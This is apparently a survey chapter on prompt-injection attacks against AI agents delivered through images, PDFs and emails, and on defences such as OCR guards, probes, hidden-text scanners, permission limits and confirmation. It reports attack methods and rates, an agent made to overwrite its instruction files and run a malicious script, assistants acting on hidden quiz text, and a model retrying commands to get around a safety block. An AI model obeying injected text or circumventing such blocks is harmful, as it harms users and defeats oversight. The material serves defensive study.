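Websites that sell advertising space or display merchants' photographs let outsiders supply part of what appears on the screen. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) limited their attacker to one such region of a trusted page. The attacker could replace the picture there but could not change the site's code, its buttons or the rest of the page.

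The researchers used 163 recorded tasks from 137 real websites. In one task, the user wants to add a television series to a watchlist, while the advertiser wants the agent to click a button in an advertisement. The main agent, SeeAct, first describes its next action in words and then selects the matching element on the page. The researchers tested it with four open models, whose internals the attacker knew.

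| Model | Description matched the attacker's goal | Agent selected the attacker's action and element |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.1% | 95.6% |

In a test with OpenClaw, which chooses its action in a single step, the rate was 98.5 percent.

These rates are much higher than AgentHijack's 20.3 percent, but they measure an earlier stage of an attack. The agents only predicted actions from recorded screenshots, so no website had to respond and nobody lost money. Clicking one button is also easier than opening a terminal and typing a command correctly.

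The attacker also knew what the user would ask the agent to do, which a real advertiser would not. Dai and colleagues prepared each picture for a particular page and request, which took about an hour. They acknowledge that the attack works less well when the agent uses a different screen resolution, but they give no figures.

The attack also transferred poorly to commercial models. Pictures prepared on LLaVA succeeded in 8.4 percent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 13.2 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Simply writing the instruction in the same region worked more often on GPT-5.4, in 13.5 percent of cases.

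To test how noticeable the pictures were, the researchers showed 30 people pairs of attacked screenshots and asked which one looked malicious. Participants chose the MIRAGE picture in 22 of 300 comparisons according to the results table, although the paper's text mentions only 8. By either count, it was less conspicuous than the other attacks, several of which placed visible text on the page. The participants did not compare it with an untouched page, so the test did not measure how often someone would notice a MIRAGE picture on its own.

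### Readable instructions against commercial models

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models by placing a line of readable text in a picture of a document. The attacker had only black-box access but could make up to 1,600 attempts per case, revising the text after each reply. Each model had to answer 100 ordinary questions about documents.

In one test, the model's standing instructions contained invented personal details and told it to keep them private. In the other, the attacker tried to make the model produce a specific tool call, and the attack succeeded only if the function name and every argument were exactly right.

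| Model | Revealed a private detail | Made the exact tool call | Made the exact tool call, earlier text-in-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% | 18% |

Three open models were more vulnerable to the tool-call attack, with rates between 85 and 100 percent.

Chen and colleagues also tried three kinds of tuned picture, all prepared on other models. Two failed against all six models, and the third produced the exact tool call in at most 10 percent of cases. Together with MIRAGE's poor transfer, these results suggest that readable words are a greater threat to commercial models than tuned patches, at least while companies keep the models' internals secret. Text refined on Claude Opus 4.7 transferred better, producing the right tool call in 20 percent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

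The tool-call rates correspond roughly to the middle stage of AgentHijack, because the model issued a valid call but no software had to carry it out. The rates may be too high for agents that work from screenshots, because the researchers put each picture in the user's message, whereas Anthropic's computer-use software returns screenshots as tool results. Developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user's messages, so Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well in tool results, but they did not test this.

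They did test a more complete agent, a simulation of OpenClaw connected to a public channel on the chat service Discord. A stranger in the channel tried to make the agent overwrite one of the instruction files it loads whenever it starts. Text messages alone never succeeded with GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32 percent of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messages combined with a picture succeeded in 90 percent of cases with GPT-5.5 and 100 percent with Gemini. The team then used one such combination in an end-to-end attack on a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate.

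### When extracting the text helps

A screenshot is a picture, so a text-based guard must first extract the words using optical character recognition (OCR). *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combined OCR with a check of the picture itself.

SnapGuard receives only the screenshot, not the page's code or the user's request. It measures how much edge strength varies across the image, because the attacked screenshots in the researchers' data tended to be unusually smooth. It also runs OCR twice, the second time with the lightest areas inverted to reveal pale text on a white background. It then searches the extracted text for phrases that invite a click, ask for a password or tell the agent to change its task.

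The table compares SnapGuard with two other detectors, GPT-4o and PromptArmor, on six of the eight attack sets. GPT-4o received the picture and a request to look for injections. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injected instructions in text, received the words extracted by OCR.

| Attack | SnapGuard | GPT-4o | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions on web pages and in apps | 81% | 93% | 78% |
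| Instructions in users' posts | 71% | 92% | 38% |
| Pop-ups that ask for a click | 70% | 84% | 0% |
| Pixels altered across the page | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered product images | 75% | 4% | 0% |
| Altered product images in full screenshots | 13% | 0% | 0% |

OCR is most useful when the text openly gives the agent an order that the user would not expect on that page. It helps much less with pop-ups, because legitimate websites also ask people to click things. When an attack alters pixels, OCR has no instruction to extract, and PromptArmor detected none of these attacks. SnapGuard, which checks the picture itself, had detection rates of 13 to 75 percent on them.

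This test did not include the AgentHijack or MIRAGE attacks. Their patches fill only part of the screen, so they might barely change a measurement taken over the whole screenshot.

SnapGuard detected 66 percent of attacks on average and took 1.8 seconds per screenshot, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o. But it wrongly flagged 14 percent of harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o flagged none. At that rate, a task with 20 harmless screenshots would trigger almost three false alarms on average, which is too many if each one stops the agent.

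In one defence that Chen and colleagues tested, a smaller model extracted the text and removed anything that looked like an injection. The main model then received the cleaned text together with the original picture. Tool-call attacks still succeeded in 38 percent of cases on GPT-5.5, 19 percent on Claude Opus 4.7 and 46 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably because the models could still read the instruction in the picture. Supplying all the extracted text, labelled as untrusted, worked better, with attacks succeeding in 21, 6 and 5 percent of cases respectively. The team did not adapt its attack to any of these defences. A filter would be more useful if it could withhold the picture or stop the tool call.

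Some attacks also use readable text that looks innocent. Zhang and colleagues built pop-ups that resemble routine notices, such as a message that the user's session has expired. The button leads to an attacker's page or starts a download, but the screenshot does not show its destination. A filter may therefore find nothing clearly malicious, even when OCR extracts every word correctly.

The researchers distinguished three levels of success: the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, or completes the attacker's goal. They then let an attacker revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. Computer-use agents completed the attacker's goal in an average of 91.87 percent of cases across ten defence set-ups, and browser-use agents did so in 91.99 percent across eleven. The defences tested included SnapGuard.

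These averages measure the last of the three levels, so they are closer to real harm than a count of clicks. But on fake sign-in pages, typing any text counted as success, even if it wasn't a working password. A guard that can read the page's code has an advantage because it could check where a button leads before the agent clicks it.

### A probe with an AUC of 0.998

A detector could avoid OCR by using a **probe**, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states. These are the numbers the model computes between receiving a screenshot and choosing an action. Like the attention monitor for AudioHijack, a probe needs access to the model's internals. In principle, it could detect an attack before the model produces any output, even if the screen contains no suspicious words.

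In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with recorded web tasks. They added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each task. On 20 test tasks, the probe separated the screenshots with banners from about 200 clean ones with an AUC of 0.998.

The probe could have reached this near-perfect score by detecting banners rather than malicious meaning, because only the attacked screenshots had an added banner. Li and colleagues therefore made new banners with the same position, colour and font but different contents, and applied the same probe without retraining it.

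| Content of the banner | AUC, this banner against clean screenshots | AUC, malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated gibberish from clean screenshots as well as it separated attacks from them, but it could not tell gibberish from malicious instructions. It appears to have learned mainly to recognise text banners that look like the attacks, whatever the text means. Such a detector could raise false alarms on harmless, similar-looking banners.

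The meaning of the text may still have had some influence, because malicious banners tended to score higher than harmless instructions. But the harmless set had only five different texts, and with 20 test tasks all these comparisons are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gibberish comparison runs from 0.327 to 0.647, which does not rule out a moderate difference.

The probe also responded to harmless banners that closely matched the attacks. It had looked more selective in an earlier check, where the harmless banners differed from the attacks in colour and length and scored only 0.537 against clean screenshots.

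Injections placed in the page's code or in a tool's output caused a similar problem. Probes trained on these reached AUCs of 0.705 and 0.771, but a classifier given only four numbers, including how much the injection lengthened the prompt, reached 1.000. A probe trained on both kinds of text injection scored 0.512 on the malicious banners, close to chance, so there was no sign that it had learned a general concept of a malicious instruction that carried over from text to pictures.

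The labels in this study also recorded only whether an injection was present, not whether it worked. The researchers replayed each task with the correct earlier actions, so an error at one step could not carry over to the next. Even a probe that recognised malicious meaning would not show which of those banners could have changed the agent's actions.

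## Hidden text in documents and email (2025 and 2026)

A PDF or an email can contain text that a user watching an agent's screen never sees, unlike a pop-up or a planted forum post. This is possible because the software that draws a page and the software that extracts its text rely on different parts of the file.

### One file, two versions

A PDF stores the text on a page as character codes and their positions. A viewer displays the page by looking up the shape for each code in the font. Software that copies or searches the text instead looks up the letter for each code in a separate table. The font and the table can differ, so a code that appears as an R on the page can be extracted as an A.

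Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that this separation is deliberate because it supports searching, copying and accessibility. A document's author can also attach replacement text to part of a page.

Liu and Ming found 25 ways to make the text a program extracts from a document differ from the text a reader sees. Eleven add hidden words, for example by making them transparent or placing them off the page. The other 14 work without hidden words, by substituting other text for what the page shows, changing the order in which programs extract visible words, or using incomplete font data that programs interpret differently.

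The researchers sent test documents to seven commercial AI services. Every service gave answers based on the extracted version for at least 12 of the 25 methods, and the most exposed service did so for 21. When they removed the mismatch from the same documents, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content. The documents contained false statements rather than instructions, so the study measured which version reached the model, not whether the model would follow hidden instructions.

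Anthropic's models also receive each page as an image, but this did not prevent the errors. Three Claude models of different sizes were all vulnerable to the same 15 methods, which suggests that the shared PDF software mattered more than the model's ability.

Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 methods on documents of up to 80 pages, probably because it worked from page images. At 120 pages, 21 methods succeeded. The service gave the user no sign that its processing had changed.

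Emails have a similar weakness because a message can contain both formatted and plain-text versions. In TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents*, Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint described recent attacks in which the two versions were completely different. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that whether the hidden words reach an assistant depends on how its software extracts the message.

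### The sixth quiz problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (James Howard, November 2026) describes a small experiment with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. Howard made a second PDF that looked the same but contained extra text only software could extract, including a sixth problem (solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0).

Howard gave each version to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge when given the ordinary PDF. They also solved the sixth problem when given the altered one, correctly factoring it into (t − 3)(t − 8) = 0 to get 3 and 8.

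The hidden text also asked the assistants to identify themselves, deal with a cryptographic signature and include a line from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly did any of this. Claude noted that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page and said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but it solved the sixth problem anyway.

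The answer was correct and harmless, but the user had not asked for it. As Howard argues, the user had authorised the assistants to answer the quiz, not to treat all text in the file as new assignments. Whoever wrote the hidden text had added to the task. A hidden line in an order form could likewise add an item to a purchase, and an agent could then carry out every step of that purchase correctly.

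The assistants' behaviour is defensible because the user asked for a complete answer sheet, the file contained six problems, and both assistants disclosed where the sixth came from, so a teacher could delete it. Disclosure may come too late, though, when an agent has already spent money.

The experiment produced only four answer sheets, one per assistant for each version of the quiz, so it cannot give a failure rate or show how other models would behave. Howard also did not control how either assistant processed the PDF. The assistants may have rejected requests that looked like orders to an AI and accepted one that looked like schoolwork, but testing two assistants on one quiz is not enough to establish that. The result does not show that either assistant would have added a harmful task.

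### Hidden requests to AI reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that some researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv, one more than the newspaper had found. Most of the hidden instructions were to write a positive review or recommend acceptance. Three manuscripts contained more detailed instructions, which listed the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention.

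The actual number may be higher than eighteen, because authors could include a hidden prompt in a confidential submission and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Lin found no hidden prompts on four other preprint servers or in published, peer-reviewed papers.

By November 2026, Taylor & Francis had retracted a paper from a biomechanics journal because its hidden prompts breached the publisher's policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) notes that the authors confirmed adding a prompt to a revised version of the manuscript. The prompt therefore could not have influenced reviews of the earlier version.

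Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found another prompt in a preprint figure, written in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. Brown had searched the PDF for a single word common in such prompts. The journal version did not contain the text, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026).

People have tried the same thing in other documents. For *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) collected 113 documents with hidden prompts, of which 65 were CVs. In almost all the CVs, the prompt was an instruction to recommend the candidate or do something similar. In August 2026 Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden prompts in US court filings and had hidden more after being caught.

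These cases show that people tried to influence AI systems, but none shows that a hidden prompt changed a decision. A hidden prompt has no effect if the reviewer doesn't use AI, and it may fail even if the reviewer does. In Lin's test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for a negative or critical review.

Experiments show that the method can work. Lin cites one in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. Tomorrow's Publisher reports that in a simulation of medical peer review in *JAMA Network Open*, hidden instructions raised recommendations to accept from none to nearly all in some conditions. Conferences now also use AI reviewers officially. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that the AAAI-26 conference added a labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers.

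Some authors say they hid prompts to catch reviewers who break a ban on using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe when the prompt asks for praise, since a prompt that didn't benefit the author would catch them just as well. Some hidden prompts are genuine traps, however. A hidden prompt in one preprint in Murray's collection told an AI reviewer only to include a telltale phrase, and *IntraGuard* (2026) describes how conference committees can hide text in papers to deter reviewers from giving them to a chatbot. A detector of hidden text would flag these traps too. Guidelines in South Korea now ban hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

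### Phishing emails for people and their assistants

The security company Barracuda reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025). In October 2026 it described a phishing email with separate attacks on the recipient and their AI assistant. The email resembled internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that if the recipient ignored the email, hidden instructions could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox.

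In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained instructions for the assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who had learned to distrust such a request in an email might still follow it in a summary from a trusted tool. Barracuda did not say how widespread the two-part campaign was, and Mascellino reports no victims.

*Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Barracuda identified more than one million phishing emails with hidden text meant to mislead AI-powered filters. The hidden text was harmless filler, not instructions. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes a fake health insurance email that contained a fictional story, perhaps so that a filter would mistake the email for a creative newsletter.

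The OECD's automatically generated entry, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), says the campaign harmed users and organisations. But the figure of over one million counts emails, so it doesn't show how many people opened them or lost money.

Zscaler, another security company, found a website that posed as software documentation and used hidden text to tell AI agents to buy a $3 licence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler sent its own agent to the site with 26 different models, and four made the payment. This was a controlled test, so it doesn't show that a real user lost money.

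### When only the machine sees the words

Hidden text is easier for a text-based guard to detect than AudioHijack or ultrasonic commands, for which a transcript provides little evidence. The attacker's words are ordinary characters in the file, so the guard can read exactly what the model will read, even though the user can't see the text. Brown found one such prompt using only a word search.

However, a filter that looks only for malicious phrases can't distinguish hidden text from visible text. It would flag a paper about prompt injection that quotes many malicious prompts in plain view, as Murray's does.

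Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, argue that guards often check a PDF too late, after software has reduced it to plain text and may have discarded the positions, colours and other details that would show which words were invisible. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a general text classifier, missed many of the attacks when given only the extracted text.

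Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector, which combined the words with the document's structure, was 95.9 percent accurate on 973 attacks and 973 matching harmless files. Their simpler model, which used only the words, scored perfectly but failed their checks for shortcuts, so it had probably learned quirks of the generated files, much as the probe in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* had learned to recognise banners. They caution that even the combined detector's results don't show broad robustness in real use.

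Software can also remove hidden text without analysing its meaning. Barracuda recommends this for email. It could also have kept the sixth problem from Howard's assistants, which a filter for malicious phrases would probably have let through because it looked like ordinary algebra. But the software has to detect every way of hiding text. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor with filters for this purpose, and it stopped only 3 of the 11 hiding methods.

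Short pieces of hidden text are especially hard to remove. The service for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, mostly dropped whole hidden paragraphs but usually let through a few hidden characters at the end of a visible reference code. An attacker may need only a few characters to alter an invoice number or a bank account number.

### Comparing the page with its text

A more general check asks whether the extracted words appear on the page, however the author hid them. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, does this in three steps:

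1. It compares each block of extracted text with a list of phrases typical of hidden prompts, such as requests for a good review.
2. If a block looks suspicious, it draws that part of the page as an image and runs OCR on it.
3. It reports any suspicious words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR result.

PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents and did not flag six others whose prompts were visible. It also flagged 3 of the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. All three were false alarms, which is a false positive rate of about 0.09 percent. At that rate, a service that checked 2,000 harmless documents a day would get about two false alarms daily.

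The perfect detection score is less impressive than it looks because Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for typical prompt phrases, and the tool's first step looks for similar phrases. An unusual prompt could escape both the search and the first step. The first step would probably not flag the sixth quiz problem, so the tool would never compare it with the page. Comparing every block with the page would catch such additions but also produce more false alarms.

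The ICML result is also hard to interpret. The organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Authors may have removed the prompts from the final versions, or the tool may have missed them.

The comparison looks for missing words and ignores their order, so it would also fail to detect when software extracts a table's visible entries in the wrong order.

PhantomLint took about 68 seconds to check each conference paper on a 2021 laptop. A conference could check all its submissions on a few computers, but a user who wants a quick summary would not wait that long for each file. Liu and Ming built a scanner that takes less than 0.3 seconds because it looks only for structures in the file that could cause a mismatch.

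### Honest mismatches

Many harmless files contain such structures. Liu and Ming ran their scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers.

| What the scanner flagged | Web PDFs | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Text that overrides what the page shows | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Unclear reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Fonts that leave software to guess the letters | 0.24% | 6.81% |

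Scanning 2,000 academic papers would trigger about 136 font warnings, too many for the scanner to block files automatically. The team inspected 30 font warnings and found them all harmless, mostly caused by typesetting software common in science. Columns and tables often cause the reading-order warnings. Liu and Ming therefore recommend using the scanner to select files for a closer comparison.

**Accessibility labels** differ from the page on purpose. A photo description gives blind readers words that sighted readers don't need, so a strict comparison of the extracted text with the page would flag it. The low rates for overriding text are encouraging, but files designed for accessibility could have many more labels than typical web PDFs. Removing the labels would make an assistant less useful to the people who rely on them. A blind user may also hear the extracted text through a screen reader,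 and could then miss content that appears only on the drawn page.

**Scanned pages** are images, and scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make them searchable. A rule against invisible text would flag the whole layer. Comparing the layer with the words in the image should cause fewer false alarms, because a legitimate layer should repeat those words, but a smudge or handwriting can still cause a mismatch. Thienpreecha and Subramanian left scans out of their benchmark, and Murray tested mostly papers and CVs, so the false positive rate on scans remains unknown.

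OCR also makes mistakes on ordinary documents. Two of PhantomLint's three false alarms involved non-English characters, and the third involved very small print. OCR can read text too faint for people to see, which would make a hidden instruction look visible. Murray reduced this risk by blurring low-contrast areas first. Services that use only page images have the same problem, since a model may read faint text that the user overlooks.

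When an assistant finds a mismatch, it could show the user the extra words before acting on them instead of rejecting the file, much as Trail of Bits recommends previewing a shrunken picture. In Howard's experiment, seeing the extra words would have let the user decide whether the sixth problem belonged to the quiz.

Comparing a page with its extracted text cannot detect manipulation in the visible wording, because the two match. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science, raised its average rating from Gemini 3 Flash by 1.31 points out of 10. The strongest version of the attack succeeded about 38 percent of the time and cost about a dollar per paper. The new wording is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

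## Text guards and limits on action across the channels

Comparing a PDF page with its extracted text can reveal hidden words, but not whether an agent should act on them. Developers usually rely on text-based guards for that, most of which were designed for typed text. When the input is audio, an image or a document, such a guard can check only the words that reach it. Other safeguards limit what an agent can do, whether or not anyone notices the attack.

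### What each guard receives

An **injection classifier** labels text as harmless or as an attack. It usually receives the outside material, such as an email, but not the user's request. Meta's PromptGuard was built for this, but a general language model can do it too. *PromptArmor* (2025) used GPT-4.1 as the filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that work with emails and similar text. None of the four attacks tested succeeded, whereas attackers achieved 29.89 percent of their goals against a simpler defence that repeats the user's request. The tests did not include white-box attacks.

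**Marking**, also called spotlighting, adds delimiters or other markers to outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's words. A **warning** is an extra instruction, such as one to ignore commands in documents. The agent's own model receives both along with the attack, so they help only if it takes them into account.

**Instruction ranking** changes the model instead of the prompt. Developers train the model to give the most authority to their own standing instructions, less to the user's messages, and the least to tool results and documents. The model ranks each message by the role label that the surrounding software gives it, so it can ignore an order in a document even if the order doesn't look malicious. But if the software gives an attacker's text the wrong label, the model gives that text the wrong authority.

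*AutoDojo* (2026) compared several guards on text agents. These results are for its daily-life tasks, using attacks that the benchmark generates instead of a fixed list.

| Guard | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 90.5% | 82% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 40% | 60% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
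| Spotlighting | 35% | 55% | 83% | 89% |
| PromptGuard | 30% | 65% | 87.5% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 5% | 5% | 19% | 20.5% |

PIGuard, another classifier, stopped most attacks but also prevented the agent from doing nearly all useful work. It did much better on shopping tasks with GPT-4o-mini, where attack success fell from 40.6 to 13.3 percent and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as it did without PIGuard. Both models are fairly old, and the completion rates change in steps of five points, so a small difference may come from a single task.

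Results for instruction ranking also depend on how researchers run the test. *Heads of Security* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted input. Attacks succeeded in 5 percent of 100 cases, compared with 16 percent for the unprotected Llama model. The SecAlign project's own test software gives a rate of 0.5 percent, but it counts unusable output as a failed attack, so a model that produced nothing useful would score well. In that set-up, a reminder of the user's task cut the attack success rate on the unprotected model from 46 to 10 percent, but a stronger injection still succeeded 59 percent of the time.

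### When the order appears in the text

A chained voice agent transcribes audio before passing it to its language model, so a garbled or ultrasonic command reaches the model as plain text. If a voicemail contains an order to forward bank statements, a classifier can flag it, and a model trained to rank instructions by source can treat it as part of the message. If the same order comes through the live microphone, the software labels it as the user's, and the model gives it the user's priority.

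A text guard needs OCR to read the words in a picture. A filter's score on emails may not predict how well it works on those words, because ordinary web pages also tell people to click and buy things.

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen and colleagues also tested warnings as a defense against readable instructions in pictures of documents. The table shows how often each model still made the attacker's exact tool call.

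| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to use only tools the user asked for | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Filtered text from OCR, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |

The warning about tools greatly reduced successful attacks on Claude and Gemini but hardly affected GPT-5.5, so a developer who changes models has to test the warning again. The measured attack success rates may also be too low, because the team did not adapt its images to the defences.

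In these tests, the models still received the original picture. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) describes TaCo-Guard, a guard for wearable cameras that edits the picture before the agent's model receives it. The guard runs OCR, has a language model score each piece of text for risk, and blurs the risky parts. Harmless signs and labels stay readable, which keeps the camera more useful than a rule to ignore all text would. Like any guard based on OCR, it can't act on text that the OCR misses.

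*Render Before Reading* proposes the opposite conversion, which turns untrusted text into a plain black-on-white image and gives the model that image instead of the text. The user's request and the tool descriptions remain text. This can help if a model is less likely to follow instructions in images, perhaps because developers train it to follow instructions mostly in text. Converting untrusted text to synthetic speech worked about as well.

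The success of *Repeat-After-Me* shows that a picture alone does not reliably protect an agent. But the attackers in those tests could choose where to put their words. Moving the line from the top of the picture to the centre cut the attack's success rate from 47 to 0 percent on GPT-5.5, and from 85 to 63 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A defender who draws the image controls its layout but not the attacker's wording.

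Training on text can also protect a model against injections written in pictures. *SecPO* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B only on written injections, then attacking it with up to 1,600 *Repeat-After-Me* attempts per case. No attack succeeded for any of the three goals tested, while attacks on the unprotected model and on Meta-SecAlign had success rates of 77 to 100 percent. On ordinary questions about documents, the trained model scored 95.2 percent, compared with 96.0 percent for the unprotected version. However, this result comes from one model, and Meta-SecAlign's failure shows that training against injection doesn't always carry over to pictures.

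Published tests of text guards on transcribed speech are scarce. The closest is a comparison in *Piggybacking on Perception*, where two prompt warnings reduced attacks less than separating the voices did. The comparison did not include an injection classifier for transcripts. Such a classifier might do worse than on written text, because transcripts contain recognition errors and lack the formatting that can make a written injection easier to detect.

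### When the text is harmless but the model receives an order

An injection classifier that checks only transcripts or OCR text, however accurate, would probably find nothing suspicious in an AudioHijack recording or a tuned image patch.

Marking and instruction ranking may not help much either, because an AudioHijack recording contains no instruction that the model could assign to a source. SecPO succeeded in a test where the pictures contained readable words, so its success doesn't settle whether better training would help against such recordings.

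A guard can instead check each tool call before the software runs it. The guard can read the address and file name in a call that sends bank statements to a stranger, but it also needs the user's request to judge whether the call makes sense.

*ToolSafe* (2026) found that most of the guard models it tested were good at catching unsafe tool calls that users had requested, but much worse when the calls resulted from injections. Many also flagged harmless calls as unsafe if the conversation history contained an injection, so they seem to have reacted to suspicious words as well as to the action. After an AudioHijack attack, the transcript would contain no such words, and the guard would have to rely on the tool call and the rest of the response.

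*WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that receives the screenshot and the page's code at every step, while the agent works out its next action. If the guard objects, the action runs only if a person explicitly approves it, and the task ends if they don't. Because the guard receives the screenshot, it can examine attacks that OCR misses, but a tuned patch could also mislead it. An attacker would probably have to tune the patch for both the agent and the guard, since patches have so far transferred poorly between models.

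### When the order reads like a normal request

A request for airplane mode, a notice that a session has expired and a sixth algebra problem all look harmless. A classifier that checks only wording couldn't block them without also blocking many legitimate messages. Checking whether an instruction fits the user's task is more useful.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a guard that makes this comparison for web agents. The guard quotes suspicious text from a screenshot and rewrites it as a short command, or records that it contains no instruction. A model then receives only this command and the user's request, and decides whether following the command would depart from the request. Because the model doesn't see the screenshot, altered pixels can't influence its decision directly, though they could still affect which words the guard quotes.

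Such a comparison should catch an order to forward bank statements when the user asked only for a voicemail summary. It would probably let through the sixth quiz problem, because solving one more problem fits a request for a complete answer sheet. Instruction ranking has a similar weakness when the user tells an agent to do what a file says, because the user has given the file some authority.

If an ultrasonic command arrives while the user is silent, the software labels it as the user's only request, so there is no other request to compare it with. Protection then has to come from checking the sound or limiting the agent's actions.

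### Giving an agent less to misuse

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. An agent that can summarise voicemail but can't send messages can't forward bank statements, whether the instruction arrives as an ultrasonic command, a tuned image patch or hidden text in a PDF.

The attack on OpenClaw in *Repeat-After-Me* shows why permission to change files matters. A stranger made the agent overwrite one of its own instruction files, which raised a message from the lowest level of authority to the highest, where it would stay until someone removed it. If the software had stopped the agent from writing to those files, the stranger could not have raised the message this way, even if the agent had obeyed the picture.

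Many useful agents need dangerous combinations of tools, though. The image-scaling attack that stole calendar data required an agent that could read a calendar and send email, but an agent also needs both abilities to arrange a meeting. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same objection to relying on permissions alone. If an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still make it put private data into a plausible message.

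### Asking the user outside the affected channel

AudioHijack offers some evidence that confirmation helps. The attack that made the model read the calendar and then email it succeeded in only 59 percent of trials on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user before sending the email. Chen and colleagues report that the model made the required calls in 63 percent of trials, nearly always correctly, so most of the failures came before the email was ready to send.

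This was one model's tendency, and the software didn't enforce it. The attack succeeded much more often on the other two models with tools. The test also doesn't show how many people would have approved the email, because trials in which the model stopped to ask counted as failed attacks. An adaptive attacker might prepare a recording that makes the model skip the question.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for a written policy on when agents should stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions.

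| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy helped the older model a lot and the newer one only slightly. These tests measured the agents' own mistakes, not their response to an attacker, so they are indirect evidence about injection. The policy is text the model has to follow, so an attack that overrides the user's instructions might override the policy too.

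Software can enforce the rule by refusing to run a tool until it receives approval. The agent may still try to get the same result another way. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks unsafe ones. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a block in 5 percent of test runs at its highest reasoning effort, mostly by retrying similar commands, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. A block therefore has to cover every tool that could produce the same result as the blocked command.

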